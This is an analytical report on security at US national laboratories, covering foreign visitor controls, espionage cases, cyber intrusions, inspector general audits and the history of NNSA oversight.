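The government has good reasons to leave details out of its public notices. If it described the contents of a missing item, a foreign intelligence service would learn whether the item was worth looking for. But the omissions make it hard to judge how much damage a lapse did. The summaries of the Nevada, Los Alamos and Sandia notices give the type of violation and the proposed fine, but don't name anyone who might have received the information.

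The department usually kept its internal security reviews secret too. Livermore's contractor once broke with this practice to announce that an inspection had confirmed improvements since a "disastrous" review in April 2008 (Lobsenz, *Livermore Lab Says New Review Shows Improved Security*). Contractors have more reason to publicize a good review than a bad one.

The date of a notice is also a poor guide to when security failed.

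| Site | When the lapse began | When the contractor noticed | Preliminary notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia, slides | 1997 | 2012 | May 2015 |
| Los Alamos, missing item | 2007 | December 2012 | May 2015 |
| Nevada, disclosure | 2010 | By September 2014 | September 2014 |
| Santa Barbara, unapproved systems | By March 2024 | March 2024 | October 2026 |

The two notices issued to the weapons laboratories in 2015 concerned mistakes from 1997 and 2007 that staff discovered in 2012. Counting notices by year would therefore wrongly suggest that 2015 was a bad year for the laboratories.

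More citations can be a sign of better security. Sandia learned of its first five missing items because it could compare the vault's contents with a tracking system. A laboratory that let staff keep such items in their desks and never counted them would have had no missing items to report. Blind counts and phone detectors should also increase recorded incidents at first, even if people lose no more items and carry in no more phones than before.

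Citations can also fall because fewer people are looking for problems. Newhouse (2026), in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, reported in October that staff losses had led the NNSA to reduce its oversight of nuclear material. Protecting classified files is a separate task, but if similar cuts reached the people who inspect information security, a fall in citations would not show that security had improved.

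Better detection doesn't explain all the incidents. At Livermore, the department linked part of the increase to incorrect signs and maps, which are a real weakness. Sandia's repeated cases with electronics are also hard to attribute to closer inspection, although the published record doesn't show whether they became more or less frequent.

The most worrying pattern is that the notices to Nevada in 2014, to Los Alamos and Sandia in 2015, and to Sandia again in 2022 all cited failures in the contractor's own investigation. These investigations are usually the first attempt to find out who had access to the information, while memories are fresh and computer logs may still exist. If the contractor does this badly, federal investigators who arrive a year or more later may no longer be able to establish whether anyone saw the information.

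## Foreign researchers, recruitment and deliberate disclosure

The national laboratories admit thousands of foreign scientists every year to do unclassified work. In fiscal years 2014 to 2016, about 55,000 foreign nationals took part in visits and assignments at Energy Department sites, according to the department's Office of Inspector General in *Followup on the Department of Energy's Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments Program* (2019). About 20,000 of them came from countries the department treats as sensitive or the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. Inspectors have found faults in the checks on these visitors for more than 20 years. But two former weapons scientists who admitted disclosing secrets, Peter Lee and Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, were American citizens, so these checks did not apply to them.

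### Why foreign scientists come

Many laboratories run machines that few universities could afford, such as particle accelerators and powerful X-ray sources. Outside scientists apply for time on these "user facilities" and bring their own experiments. Many foreign visitors are researchers from nearby institutions, according to the inspector general's *The Department's Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments Program* (2002), so a visitor from China may well be a graduate student at an American university. The laboratories also hire foreigners, as they have since the Manhattan Project, when European refugees such as Hans Bethe did much of the most important work at Los Alamos.

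None of this gives a visitor access to classified information, but a visitor may see unclassified technology that the government does not want exported. Showing it to a foreign national, even in the United States, legally counts as an export to that person's home country. The inspector general's *Contractor Compliance with Deemed Export Controls* (2004) calls this a "deemed" export. A visitor could also attack a computer network from inside the site, or get to know someone who has access to secrets.

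### How a visit is reviewed

The current rules are in the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order of 31 March 2026. At Berkeley Lab, which does no classified research, a scientist from a sensitive country goes through roughly these steps:

1. An employee who understands the work agrees to act as host and submits a request, preferably 60 days ahead.
2. The visitor supplies a CV and passport and visa details. People from a "country of risk", such as China or Russia, fill in a longer questionnaire. It covers their jobs over the past ten years, their publications and co-authors, recent money from that country's government, and close relatives who work for it.
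3. Laboratory staff enter the request in a national database, the Foreign Access Central Tracking System (FACTS), and establish whether the subject is sensitive.
4. The department's counterintelligence office arranges an "indices check", which asks other agencies whether they have information about the person.
5. The local counterintelligence office signs off, and a US citizen with written authority approves or refuses the request.
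6. The host supervises the visit, and the laboratory closes the record within 15 days of the last day of access.

An indices check is much less thorough than a clearance investigation. It could identify a known intelligence officer, but not someone American agencies have never noticed.

When a visit request from a country of risk involves an emerging technology that the department has marked as restricted, it goes to an under secretary with a written explanation of how the visit would benefit the United States. Researchers at most user facilities outside the NNSA are exempt from this extra review, which keeps the machines available to them but leaves many visits outside the strictest controls.

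The order also treats anyone born in a country of risk as a national of that country, except naturalized Americans, who get no review. A Canadian citizen born in Shanghai therefore gets the same review as a Chinese citizen.

The weapons laboratories follow the same steps, but a legal ban comes first. Since 15 April 2025, citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have been barred from the non-public areas of facilities there that directly support the NNSA's work. The ban also covers weapons plants and naval propulsion sites, which are not national laboratories. Under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*, the Energy Secretary can waive the ban for an individual by certifying four things to Congress at least 30 days ahead:

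- The visit serves national security.
- The visitor will not learn any classified information.
- The department has consulted other agencies about the risks.
- The background check found no unreported tie to those countries' military or intelligence services.

| Visitor's nationality | Open laboratory | Weapons laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the sensitive list | No indices check for ordinary subjects and areas | The same |
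| Most other sensitive countries | Check before access, except for researchers at user facilities | Check before access |
| China or Russia | Check before access, plus an under secretary's approval for some restricted subjects | Barred without a waiver or exemption |
| Iran or North Korea | Check before access, plus approval at the top of the department unless the person has a green card | Barred without a waiver or exemption |

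The law exempts green-card holders and facilities that do not directly serve the NNSA's mission. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) reported that Congress's explanatory statement allowed for dividing up places such as the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore used for both weapons work and basic science. The department's order describes the ban more broadly, as covering "any facility" of the three laboratories, and its passage on the ban does not mention green cards. A contractor who read only that passage could turn away someone the law allows in.

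### What inspectors found

The inspector general's *Safeguards Over Sensitive Technology* (2004) examined 198 agreements that Los Alamos, Sandia and Oak Ridge had with outside research partners and customers, and criticized all three laboratories.

At Los Alamos, the auditors found no record of approval for three scientists listed as Chinese or Russian who had worked on biological sensors and nanotechnology. Managers replied that two were permanent residents and the third had become an American citizen before joining the project. They also said that neither technology was sensitive under Commerce or State Department rules. The auditors answered that both were on Defense Department lists and that the project files contained no proof of citizenship. Oak Ridge had assigned foreign nationals to five possibly sensitive projects without evidence of approval.

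Sandia had misjudged foreign involvement in six cases. In one, its staff recorded no foreign partner, although a university was going to give the results to foreign officials. Six of the Sandia agreements in the sample were classified, and each needed a form setting out the security it required. No form was ever submitted for two of them, one of which was Top Secret. The department approved the other four forms an average of 583 days after the work began. None of the 198 files showed that anyone had compared partners' names with the government's lists of banned parties. Sandia had software for this but did not use it.

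The missing forms at Sandia seem more serious than the dispute at Los Alamos, which was partly about which list of technologies applied. The disputed projects involved technology that might be sensitive, not classified research, so Military.com's *LABS* overstated the finding when it reported that foreigners had worked on "secret research programs". The same article quoted the inspector general as finding no "direct evidence of a security compromise".

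Three months later, inspectors interviewed 18 hosts at Ames Laboratory in Iowa. Nine did not understand deemed exports or did not know their duties as hosts. Ames's supervisors in the department replied that the project the inspectors had questioned was basic research meant for publication. The inspectors said they were concerned about the equipment, because using it could require an export licence even if the results were public.

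By 2008 the department had fixed some earlier problems, such as out-of-date passports and visas for on-site visits. But the inspector general's *The Department's Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments Program* (2008) describes a visitor who entered a laboratory twice after hours, the month after the laboratory had revoked his assignment. His background check had expired four months earlier, but his badge still worked. Officials learned of the visits from the auditors and could not explain why he was there or where he had gone.

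At one unnamed NNSA laboratory, some foreign visitors brought laptops owned by foreign governments, universities or companies and used them unsupervised in rooms with live connections to the laboratory's unclassified internal network. The rules allowed visitors from non-sensitive countries to bring in such laptops for standalone use, but counterintelligence staff feared that someone would connect one to the network. A visitor could then have copied large amounts of data, looked for weaknesses or planted malicious code. The auditors did not report that anyone had done so.

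Auditors also kept finding errors in FACTS. In 2008 they found missing, wrong or outdated information for 104 of 188 visits (55 percent), and in 2019 they found faults in 398 of 534 (75 percent). The increase doesn't show that record-keeping got worse, because the later audit covered more kinds of information. At one site, for example, staff had not entered the approver's name for 134 visits.

The missing background checks matter more. Of the 268 visits in the 2019 sample that needed an indices check, the check was missing, late or expired for 36. All but one of those visits were at one site, which seems to have been a headquarters office, not a laboratory. The auditors found no sign of unauthorized access at any of the four sites.

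A complaint to the inspector general's hotline in February 2024 alleged that NNSA laboratories were publishing research in breach of controls on military exports. Inspectors reviewed three papers from Los Alamos and one from Livermore and did not substantiate the allegation, according to the inspector general's *Allegation Regarding National Nuclear Security Administration Laboratories Not Following Export Control Regulations* (2025). The Los Alamos papers did contain controlled information, but a Defense Department office had approved their release under an exemption in the rules. Livermore's reviewers had found no controlled information in its paper.

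NNSA officials still doubted that the Defense Department office was the right reviewer because it had no authority to interpret the export rules. The inspectors recommended asking the State Department, which administers them. Four papers are a very small sample (Los Alamos alone counted 12,263 journal publications in 2024), but the inspectors had set out to test a specific complaint.

### Recruitment by foreign governments

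Foreign governments use talent recruitment programmes to attract scientists, often by offering a salary, research money or a prestigious title. China's Thousand Talents programme is the best known. Some programmes let scientists keep their American jobs, and some tell them to hide the arrangement. A foreign government could then pay a scientist for work that American taxpayers had already funded, or the scientist could feel obliged to share unpublished results.

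Since 2020 the department has banned its own staff and laboratory employees from joining such programmes. Its order also restricts other activities sponsored by the governments of countries of risk and requires employees to disclose them. The inspector general's office asked for all disclosures from fiscal years 2021 and 2022 and received 89, covering 16 of the 17 laboratories. Its report, *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (2025), found that 49 of the 89 lacked required information. Laboratories had failed to submit quarterly reports nine times, and the federal body responsible for reviewing the reports had never done so.

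Managers accepted the recommendations but said the conclusion that national security might be unprotected was too broad for an inspection limited to reporting and administrative oversight. That objection was reasonable, because an incomplete form does not show that anyone leaked anything. The larger weakness is that the 89 disclosures came from people who had come forward, and an employee who wanted to hide a foreign post would not file one. The inspector general's investigators had reported in August 2023 that a laboratory employee falsely denied foreign activities from 2019 through 2021. The order did not specify a penalty for violations or require laboratory staff to sign an annual statement, though the department said it was adding the statement.

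### What convicted staff admitted

During the Second World War, Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass passed information about the atomic bomb from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Later convictions vary widely, and only some involved secrets.

Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Livermore and Los Alamos, pleaded guilty in December 1997 to two charges. He admitted that on a 1985 trip to China, while employed at Los Alamos, he gave Chinese scientists classified information about using lasers to simulate nuclear explosions. He also admitted lying about a 1997 trip to China, which he had described as a holiday although he lectured to scientists there. By then he worked for the defence company TRW. Prosecutors did not charge him with disclosing secrets in a 1997 lecture on detecting submarines by radar. He received a year in a halfway house, community service and a $20,000 fine.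 The government had declassified much of the laser research in the early 1990s, which probably helps explain the light sentence.

Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni worked in X Division, as Wen Ho Lee did, but left Los Alamos in 1988. Twenty years later he dealt with an undercover FBI agent who posed as a Venezuelan official. According to the Justice Department, he admitted in 2013 that he had:

- communicated Restricted Data in November 2008 and July 2009, with reason to believe it would be used to benefit Venezuela
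- sold Energy Department information
- kept national defence information at home
- lied to the FBI

A court sentenced Mascheroni to five years in prison in January 2015. His wife, Marjorie Roxby Mascheroni, who had also worked at the laboratory, admitted conspiring with him and lying to the FBI, and received a year and a day. The Venezuelan government was not involved. The case shows that Mascheroni was willing to disclose secrets, but he is known to have disclosed them only to the FBI.

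Turab Lookman, a Los Alamos scientist, pleaded guilty in January 2020 to making one false statement. He admitted telling a counterintelligence officer that he had not been recruited by the Thousand Talents programme or applied to it, when he had applied and been accepted. He received five years' probation and a $75,000 fine. Prosecutors did not charge him with disclosing secrets, and he did not admit to doing so.

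In a similar case at Sandia, Jianyu Huang, a former nanotechnology researcher, received a year and a day in prison in 2014 for taking a laboratory laptop to China and lying about it to a counterintelligence officer. He was not convicted of disclosing classified information either.

Better visitor checks would not have stopped Peter Lee or Mascheroni, who had learned their secrets as cleared American employees. Their cases don't show that foreign visitors are harmless, because the FBI investigated the two men individually, while the inspectors who reviewed visits mostly examined records and were not looking for spies.

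### The dispute over tighter limits

Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee wrote to the Energy Secretary in June 2026 asking for limits on Chinese nationals at the laboratories. They cited more than 5,000 visits in fiscal year 2025, according to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026), and called this a "systemic exposure" to an adversary. They also pointed to China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to assist state intelligence work. The senators have introduced the GATE Act to limit access.

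The number of visits doesn't show how many visitors took anything they shouldn't have. But the senators' argument about the law is reasonable, since even an honest scientist with family in China may find it hard to refuse a request from the state. There is also some evidence of harm. A 2004 audit cited a Defense Department report that students from a sensitive country had obtained technology from an Energy Department laboratory. The technology enabled their country to make a metal used in sensors and weapons.

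The Biden administration opposed the weapons-laboratory ban when it was before Congress. It argued that the department already screened visitors, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors goes too far* (2024). The inspectors' findings weaken this argument, because screening only helps if the department completes it before the visitor arrives.

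Many scientists object that limits by nationality drive away talented people and slow down research. Some of the drawbacks are already visible at Berkeley, where a job candidate from a sensitive country needs approval even to come for an interview, and reviews take almost the full 60 days. Congress has said that background checks for the weapons laboratories should take no more than 15 days. Berkeley employees from countries of risk can no longer host visitors from any sensitive country, which the laboratory acknowledged might affect their collaborations.

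Critics also fear profiling. After Wen Ho Lee's arrest, Asian American academic groups called for a boycott of jobs at the weapons laboratories. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese espionage and technology theft, after complaints that it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. The Energy Department's use of birthplace is open to the same objection. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues for vetting people according to risk instead of excluding them, though it is about AI companies.

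The department has changed its mind about how much checking is worthwhile. In a memo, the Department of Energy (2010) dropped indices checks for many visitors from sensitive countries to reduce "unnecessary administrative burdens". In late 2025 it again required most approvals before the visitor arrived, and the 2026 order requires checks before access for most people from sensitive countries. None of the inspections measured how often a check had kept out someone dangerous, so it is hard to say which policy was better.

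Congress has also tightened the rules through access restrictions in the December 2025 defence act. The ban at the weapons laboratories had been in force since April, although the Washington Times (2025) described the restrictions as new. Outside the department, the National Science Foundation decided in 2026 to ban the scientists it funds from working with nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026).

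The main proposal now is to extend the ban to all 17 national laboratories. Marco Rubio, then a senator, tried this in 2024, but Congress left it out of the final law. In August 2026, legislators drafted a new bill covering citizens of Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to *СМИ* (РИА Новости, 2026), a Russian state news agency's summary of an American press report. Exceptions would need 30 days' notice, the Energy Secretary's approval and the agreement of counterintelligence officials, according to *США могут запретить гражданам РФ и КНР доступ к нацлабораториям* (Захарова, 2026). Under the bill, a Chinese graduate student at the University of California would need the Secretary's permission to use the X-ray source at Berkeley Lab.

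## Intrusions and audit findings on the unclassified networks

In August 2026, US officials disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had entered the networks of three national laboratories two years earlier. The department's inspector general tests its unclassified networks every year and keeps finding the same kinds of weakness.

### What the networks hold

Most of the laboratories' scientific computing is unclassified. The open networks carry experimental data, simulation results, unpublished papers and email, as well as payroll and personnel files. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes decades of archived scientific data, much of it raw or unstructured.

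Some of this material is sensitive even though it isn't secret. The government restricts personal records and details of security weaknesses, for example, as "controlled unclassified information", and export rules cover some computer codes and technical data. The inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for the period to September 2025 describes a contract employee at an unnamed site who lost the job and emailed export-controlled nuclear data to a personal account.

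The laboratories protect classified files mainly by keeping them on separate networks, which have their own computers and storage and no open connection to the internet. A hacker who takes over a laboratory's email server therefore can't go directly from there to a weapons code. But this separation doesn't protect secrets that end up on the unclassified networks, as happened when Wen Ho Lee relabelled his files and when staff put classified details into ordinary emails.

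### Emails that deceived staff

In late 2007 attackers sent Oak Ridge employees legitimate-looking emails with attachments, including one about a scientific conference. The laboratory believed that about 11 people had opened the attachments, which let the attackers in. The attackers may have copied a database of people who visited the laboratory between 1990 and 2004, which included Social Security numbers.

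Attackers used a similar trick on Oak Ridge in April 2011. About 530 employees received an email about benefits that appeared to come from the human resources department, and 57 clicked on its link, which exploited a flaw in Internet Explorer. Staff noticed data leaving the network, and the laboratory disconnected from the internet while it cleaned up. The laboratory put the loss at a few megabytes, which can hold thousands of pages of text.

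In August and September 2022, Cold River, a group with links to Russia, used fake login pages to try to collect passwords from the Brookhaven, Argonne and Livermore laboratories, according to Nextgov's *Cyberattacks on Energy's National Labs Draw Lawmaker Scrutiny* (2023). The department told Newsday that it had found no evidence of compromised information. Two House committee chairmen, however, wrote that it was "unclear whether the attempted intrusions were successful", according to The Record's *Russia-linked hacking against national labs spurs inquiry from two House chairmen*.

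### Flaws in other companies' software

The more recent attackers mostly got in through commercial software, and no employee had to click on anything. In 2020 hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to a network management program from SolarWinds. Security Magazine, citing Politico, reported that officials had found suspicious activity in networks at Sandia, Los Alamos and the NNSA office that transports nuclear weapons. The department said the malware had reached only business networks.

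In 2023 a criminal gang called Cl0p exploited a flaw in a popular file-transfer program. The department confirmed that records from two of its "entities" had been compromised. Ponca City News' *Cyberattack hits US national lab, nuclear waste site* identified them as a radioactive waste site and a contractor at a national laboratory, so the headline overstates what happened to the laboratory. Cl0p announced that it had deleted all the government data it held. Fortune (2023) reported that experts who spoke to the Associated Press did not trust the claim. One knew of at least three cases in which stolen data had appeared online months after the victims paid a ransom.

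The three laboratories in the 2026 disclosure were victims of QTFY, a group that worked from a front company in Nanjing. *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026) reported that in September 2024 the group used several "zero-day" flaws (flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has released a fix) in Ivanti products. Officials did not name the laboratories.

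QTFY had two main tools. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable systems, and processed more than two million scanning and attack tasks on a single day in 2024. QTRouter relayed the hackers' traffic through infected devices such as home routers, so that an attack from China could seem to come from somewhere near the victim. Once inside a network, the hackers stole genuine login details to stay there, according to an official advisory described by Cybersecurity Dive, and from then on they would have looked much like employees.

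Kapko reported that hackers entered the laboratories' networks but did not report any theft. However, an FBI official said the company sold data and hacking services to Chinese military and intelligence agencies, according to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*. Lumen, a telecommunications company that helped the FBI, told The Hacker News for *FBI Disrupts China-Linked QTFY Infrastructure Used to Steal Data From U.S. Organizations* (2026) that the hackers "just love hitting research communities" because advanced science is so collaborative.

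In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, on servers that organizations ran themselves. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Cyber Threat Snapshot* (2025) attributes the campaign to three groups associated with China and counts more than 400 compromised organizations, including the Energy Department. The department said the attack also affected the NNSA, but only minimally, because most of its staff used Microsoft's cloud service instead.

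Attackers also "did attempt to access" SharePoint servers at Fermilab, a department spokesperson said, but staff quickly identified them and they reached no sensitive or classified data, according to Insurance Journal's *Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory Hit in Cyberattack Targeting SharePoint* (2025). This is the department's own assessment, but it is plausible because Fermilab is a particle physics laboratory that publishes most of its work.

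### Staff records at Idaho

In November 2023 thieves took the personal data of many current and former employees of Idaho National Laboratory's operating contractor, and of some workers on a nearby clean-up project. The data included home addresses, Social Security numbers and bank details, according to Cyber Security Hub's *Data breach at US nuclear energy firm leaks sensitive employee information*. It was stored in an Oracle human resources system that a vendor ran outside the laboratory. The laboratory learned of the breach on 20 November, according to its *November 2023 data breach update* (2023). TechRadar's *A top US nuclear energy testing facility has been hit* attributes the breach to SiegedSec, a group of politically motivated hackers.

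The laboratory could have lost these records even with perfect defences on its own network. They contain no nuclear secrets, but a foreign intelligence service could use them to identify people who work at a nuclear laboratory and send those employees convincing false emails.

The government has not said publicly that hackers took classified information in any of these cases. The public list of intrusions is probably incomplete. Officials disclosed the 2024 intrusions almost two years after they happened, as part of an operation to seize the hackers' websites. Laboratories can also report only the intrusions they notice.

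### The yearly evaluations

Federal law requires the inspector general to evaluate the department's unclassified cybersecurity every year. For *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program*, published in August 2025, inspectors scanned computers for known flaws and tested controls at 29 locations. They graded six of them in more detail on a five-level scale, where the fourth level counts as effective. The inspector general withheld the names of the sites, and some were headquarters offices or other places that are not national laboratories.

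The department had closed 19 of 63 recommendations from earlier years. The inspectors made 79 new ones, and the department quickly closed three of them, leaving 120 open at the end of fiscal year 2024.

| Fiscal year evaluated | Earlier recommendations closed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 27 of 35 | 77% |
| 2022 | 23 of 61 | 38% |
| 2023 | 45 of 73 | 62% |
| 2024 | 19 of 63 | 30% |

The 2024 rate is the worst of the four, but the rates vary too much to show a steady decline. Three sites asked the inspectors not to retest them in 2024 because their repairs were unfinished, and all the recommendations at those sites stayed open, including any that were nearly complete. The recommendations also range from changing a printer's default password, which takes minutes, to replacing an old application, which may take years.

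Four kinds of weakness accounted for 108 of the 123 recommendations in the 2024 evaluation, counting old and new ones together:

- **Configuration (38).** Four sites had firewall rules that let through more traffic than necessary. One of them had 66 such rules.
- **Risk management (30).** This category includes missing updates and software that its maker no longer supports. At one site, 58 of 62 workstations had serious flaws from unsupported software.
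- **Access (22).** At one site, web servers and five shared folders let anyone on the network open directories of sensitive information without a password. At another, system administrators could read details from personnel security files.
- **Monitoring (18).** One financial application kept no log of what its users did. Another system's logs did not show whether anyone had authorized a change.

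The number of flaws found at one location rose partly because inspectors tested more servers. They found more than 510 missing-update flaws on 15 servers in 2023 and 660 on 18 servers a year later, so the average rose only from about 34 per server to 37. The share of servers with such flaws rose from 67 to 94 percent, which is more worrying.

The inspectors also found that five of the six sites they graded effectively protected administrators' logins against fake login pages, and four did so for ordinary users. This is the right defence against attacks like Cold River's. But none of the six had effective controls against copying data out of the network, and three were in the bottom two levels for this.

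### Why the same weaknesses return

Part of the explanation is that software makers release fixes all the time, so a site that updates every computer in January will have new gaps by March. A recommendation to install one batch of missing updates does little good unless the site also repairs the process that missed them. At two sites, the tools for installing updates did not work properly. Another site had accidentally left a range of network addresses out of its scans, so its staff did not find the default passwords there.

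Responsibility was often unclear. At one location, two organizations each thought the other was responsible for fixing known flaws, much as Baker and Hamilton had found with the security of the emergency team at Los Alamos in 2000. At another, 13 of 25 administrators sampled had missed their yearly specialized training, but the cybersecurity team had no authority to suspend their accounts.

Old systems also stay in use longer than planned. One was last formally approved to operate in 2014. Staff began renewing the approval in 2017 but did not finish, partly because they expected to retire the system. It was still running when the inspectors arrived. At four sites, 82 of 101 systems followed a federal security standard that the government had withdrawn in September 2021. Officials blamed limited resources and other priorities.

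These findings describe weaknesses rather than breaches. The inspectors tested whether an attacker could exploit some of the flaws, but did not establish for every flaw whether anyone had exploited it. They chose the systems by judgement and warned that the results might not represent the whole department.

Carrying out every recommendation would not have kept QTFY out, because no fix was available yet for the flaw the hackers used. Better logs, tighter access and controls on outgoing data could have limited what they did next, and the inspectors found the sites weak in these areas.

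The results are even weaker evidence about the classified networks, which the inspectors did not test. The same contractors run both sets of networks, so bad habits may carry over. But a missing software update is less dangerous on a network that outsiders can't reach, where the main threat is an insider.

A newer letter from the inspector general, *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026), covers fiscal year 2025. It reports 33 findings, 13 of them repeated from earlier years, and makes 73 recommendations, nine of which managers at two locations rejected. The inspector general withheld the status of every finding, so outsiders can't calculate a closure rate to compare with the previous year's 30 percent. The inspector general's office also lost about 30 percent of its staff in 2025. Its acting head wrote that a restructuring had mitigated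 the effect on its operations, but fewer findings or citations could simply reflect fewer inspectors.

### Badges that outlasted the job

Many employees' badges both open doors and give access to computer systems, so a laboratory has to cancel them when people leave. In *Personnel Security Clearances and Badge Access Controls for Separated Employees* (2021), the inspector general examined the records of 2,703 people who had left the department's headquarters or its Albuquerque sites, including Sandia, between October 2015 and May 2018. The report gives three overall failure rates:

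- For 39 percent of the leavers, nobody had properly updated the badge database.
- For 66 percent of the badges that the database did not show as destroyed, there was no other record of destruction either.
- For 30 percent of a sample of leavers with clearances, officials had not ended the clearance within the required four working days.

The second figure refers to 303 badges, not to all 2,703 people who left. The overall rates also don't show the large difference between headquarters and the laboratory.

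| Failure | Headquarters | Sandia |
|---|---|---|
| Database not updated | 928 of 1,997 (46%) | 94 of 527 (18%) |
| No record of the badge's destruction | 197 of 222 (89%) | 0 of 76 |
| Clearance not ended in four working days | 44 of 105 (42%) | 9 of 65 (14%) |
| Clearance still active after 90 days | 24 of 105 (23%) | 1 of 65 (2%) |

The auditors credited Sandia's better results to linked computer systems and clear responsibility for each step. Headquarters passed paper forms between offices and had no rule assigning accountability. Sandia's figures cover only about a quarter of the people who left, because the laboratory gave people without clearances local badges that were not in the national database.

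The auditors learned of one former headquarters employee who had used an uncancelled badge. An official saw the person enter the building and go to a work space in a restricted area. Security staff contacted the person and recovered the badge without further trouble. The auditors reported no such case at Sandia.

The laboratories had done worse in the past. A 2005 inspection at Los Alamos found that more than 40 percent of a sample of 305 departing employees had not followed the exit procedures. The inspector general reported in *Badge Retrieval and Security Clearance Termination at Sandia National Laboratory-New Mexico* (2006) that 38 of 2,174 people with clearances who left had kept their badges. Two people in a smaller sample still had active clearances more than two years after leaving. Sandia's staff had also changed the departure dates on 21 forms. One employee said this was to make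 the laboratory's notifications look more timely, but Sandia later said it was following a recommendation to improve the process.

Livermore had similar problems in 2006 but had mostly corrected them by the time of the inspector general's *Follow-up Inspection on Security Clearance Terminations and Badge Retrieval* (2012). The laboratory had introduced a new information system and rewritten its procedures for recovering badges.

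## Oversight, penalties and reform

Security lapses have recurred at the laboratories for decades, under different contractors and rules, and reviewers have often blamed how the government supervises the work. Congress responded by creating the NNSA, which opened in March 2000, and by letting the department fine contractors. Since 2025, the NNSA has lost more than a tenth of its federal staff, and the department has cut back its rules for the laboratories.

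### Who answers for security

On paper, authority over security at a weapons laboratory follows a single chain of command. The NNSA's administrator answers to the Energy Secretary. A federal field office at each site reports to the administrator and oversees the contractor. The laboratory director, who works for the contractor, manages nearly everyone who handles secrets. At most of the other laboratories, a programme office such as the Office of Science takes the NNSA's place.

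Other officials work alongside this line but do not run laboratories. Headquarters staff write the security orders, the counterintelligence office looks for spies, and the Office of Enterprise Assessments inspects sites and investigates violations.

Responsibility can become unclear at several points. A headquarters office can write a rule without having to fund it. A field office with few specialists has to rely on the contractor's own reports. The contractor can pass work to a subcontractor, like the one whose employee took files home from Los Alamos in 2006. After a lapse, each can point to someone else who also had a part in it, as happened when the emergency team's hard drives went missing in 2000.

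### The advisory board's report of 1999

In March 1999, ten days after Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, President Clinton asked his intelligence advisers to review security at the weapons laboratories. A four-member panel led by Warren Rudman, a former Republican senator, interviewed more than 100 witnesses in about 90 days. It also examined weapons plants, such as Pantex, that are not national laboratories. The panel called the department "a dysfunctional bureaucracy that has proven it is incapable of reforming itself" (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1999).

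Much of the panel's evidence was about how the department was organized. When its members asked senior officials whom they reported to, the answer was always "It depends". Until that spring, Sandia had answered to nine different security organizations in the department. The laboratory dealt with a local office of about 55 federal employees, which was under an Albuquerque office of about 1,300, which was under a headquarters of nearly 5,000. The panel contrasted this with the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys spy satellites and managed more than 1,000 contracts with about 250 contract officers, though it acknowledged that buying satellites is different from supervising a weapons laboratory.

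The panel also argued that officials defeated reforms by waiting for the reformers to leave. The department had had nine secretaries in 22 years. A task force recommended security reforms in December 1990, and they all but disappeared when a new administration arrived two years later. A deputy secretary drew up a new list of reforms in late 1996, and the department dropped it after he left. In February 1998 President Clinton ordered changes to counterintelligence, but the department took more than a year to send the laboratories a plan for carrying them out.

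Some of the failures were basic. Three months after the Lee case became public, the panel found that an employee could still copy weapon data to a tape and walk out with it. One weapons laboratory, ordered to monitor outgoing email for secrets, was checking the messages but not the attachments.

The report's language is unusually harsh, and it relies partly on officials who spoke on condition of anonymity. It is more careful about the damage done. The panel thought the evidence of espionage fell "short of being conclusive" and complained that others had turned possible damage into "probable disaster". Energy Secretary Bill Richardson had heatedly defended his department, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Security Panel Assails Energy Dept* (1999). The panel supported many of his changes but doubted they would outlast him.

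It proposed either a semi-autonomous agency inside the department or a fully independent one like NASA. It also warned that reorganization would almost certainly not be enough, because security depended mostly on the attitudes of laboratory staff.

### How the NNSA began

Congress chose the semi-autonomous agency. Clinton signed the law in October 1999 but worried that it would keep the Secretary from managing the weapons complex, so he authorized Richardson to perform all the duties of the agency's head. Arms Control Today's *Latest Los Alamos Security Debacle Prompts Hearings on DOE* (2000) describes how Richardson then gave senior department officials parallel posts in the NNSA, a practice known as "dual-hatting". This angered the Republicans who had wanted a more independent agency, since officials with jobs in both organizations could hardly keep the two apart.

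The NNSA opened on 1 March 2000. The Senate did not confirm its first administrator, General John Gordon, until 14 June, when the Los Alamos hard drives were still missing. The loss of the drives is therefore poor evidence against the reform, which had barely started. Some senators already saw the NNSA as a temporary step and were considering a separate agency or a transfer to the Defense Department.

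### What later reviewers found

In 2002 a panel convened by the think tank CSIS still found a "complicated, layered structure" that lacked accountability, according to Government Executive's *Dysfunctional management at Energy undermines missions, says report* (2002). The department had commissioned the study.

The GAO was slightly more positive in January 2007. The NNSA had begun to build an effective security organization but could not show that it was meeting all its security objectives at all its sites. Assessments had found weaknesses in cybersecurity, and weak physical security at Sandia and at two sites that are not national laboratories, the Nevada Test Site and Y-12. The GAO credited the NNSA with clearer lines of authority and better communication, but still saw important weaknesses in its security and in its relationship with the Department of Energy.

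Congress set up a panel led by Norman Augustine, a retired aerospace executive, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral. In 2014, Augustine testified that "as implemented", the NNSA experiment "has failed", according to AIP's *Hearing Underscores Problems at the National Nuclear Security Administration* (2014).

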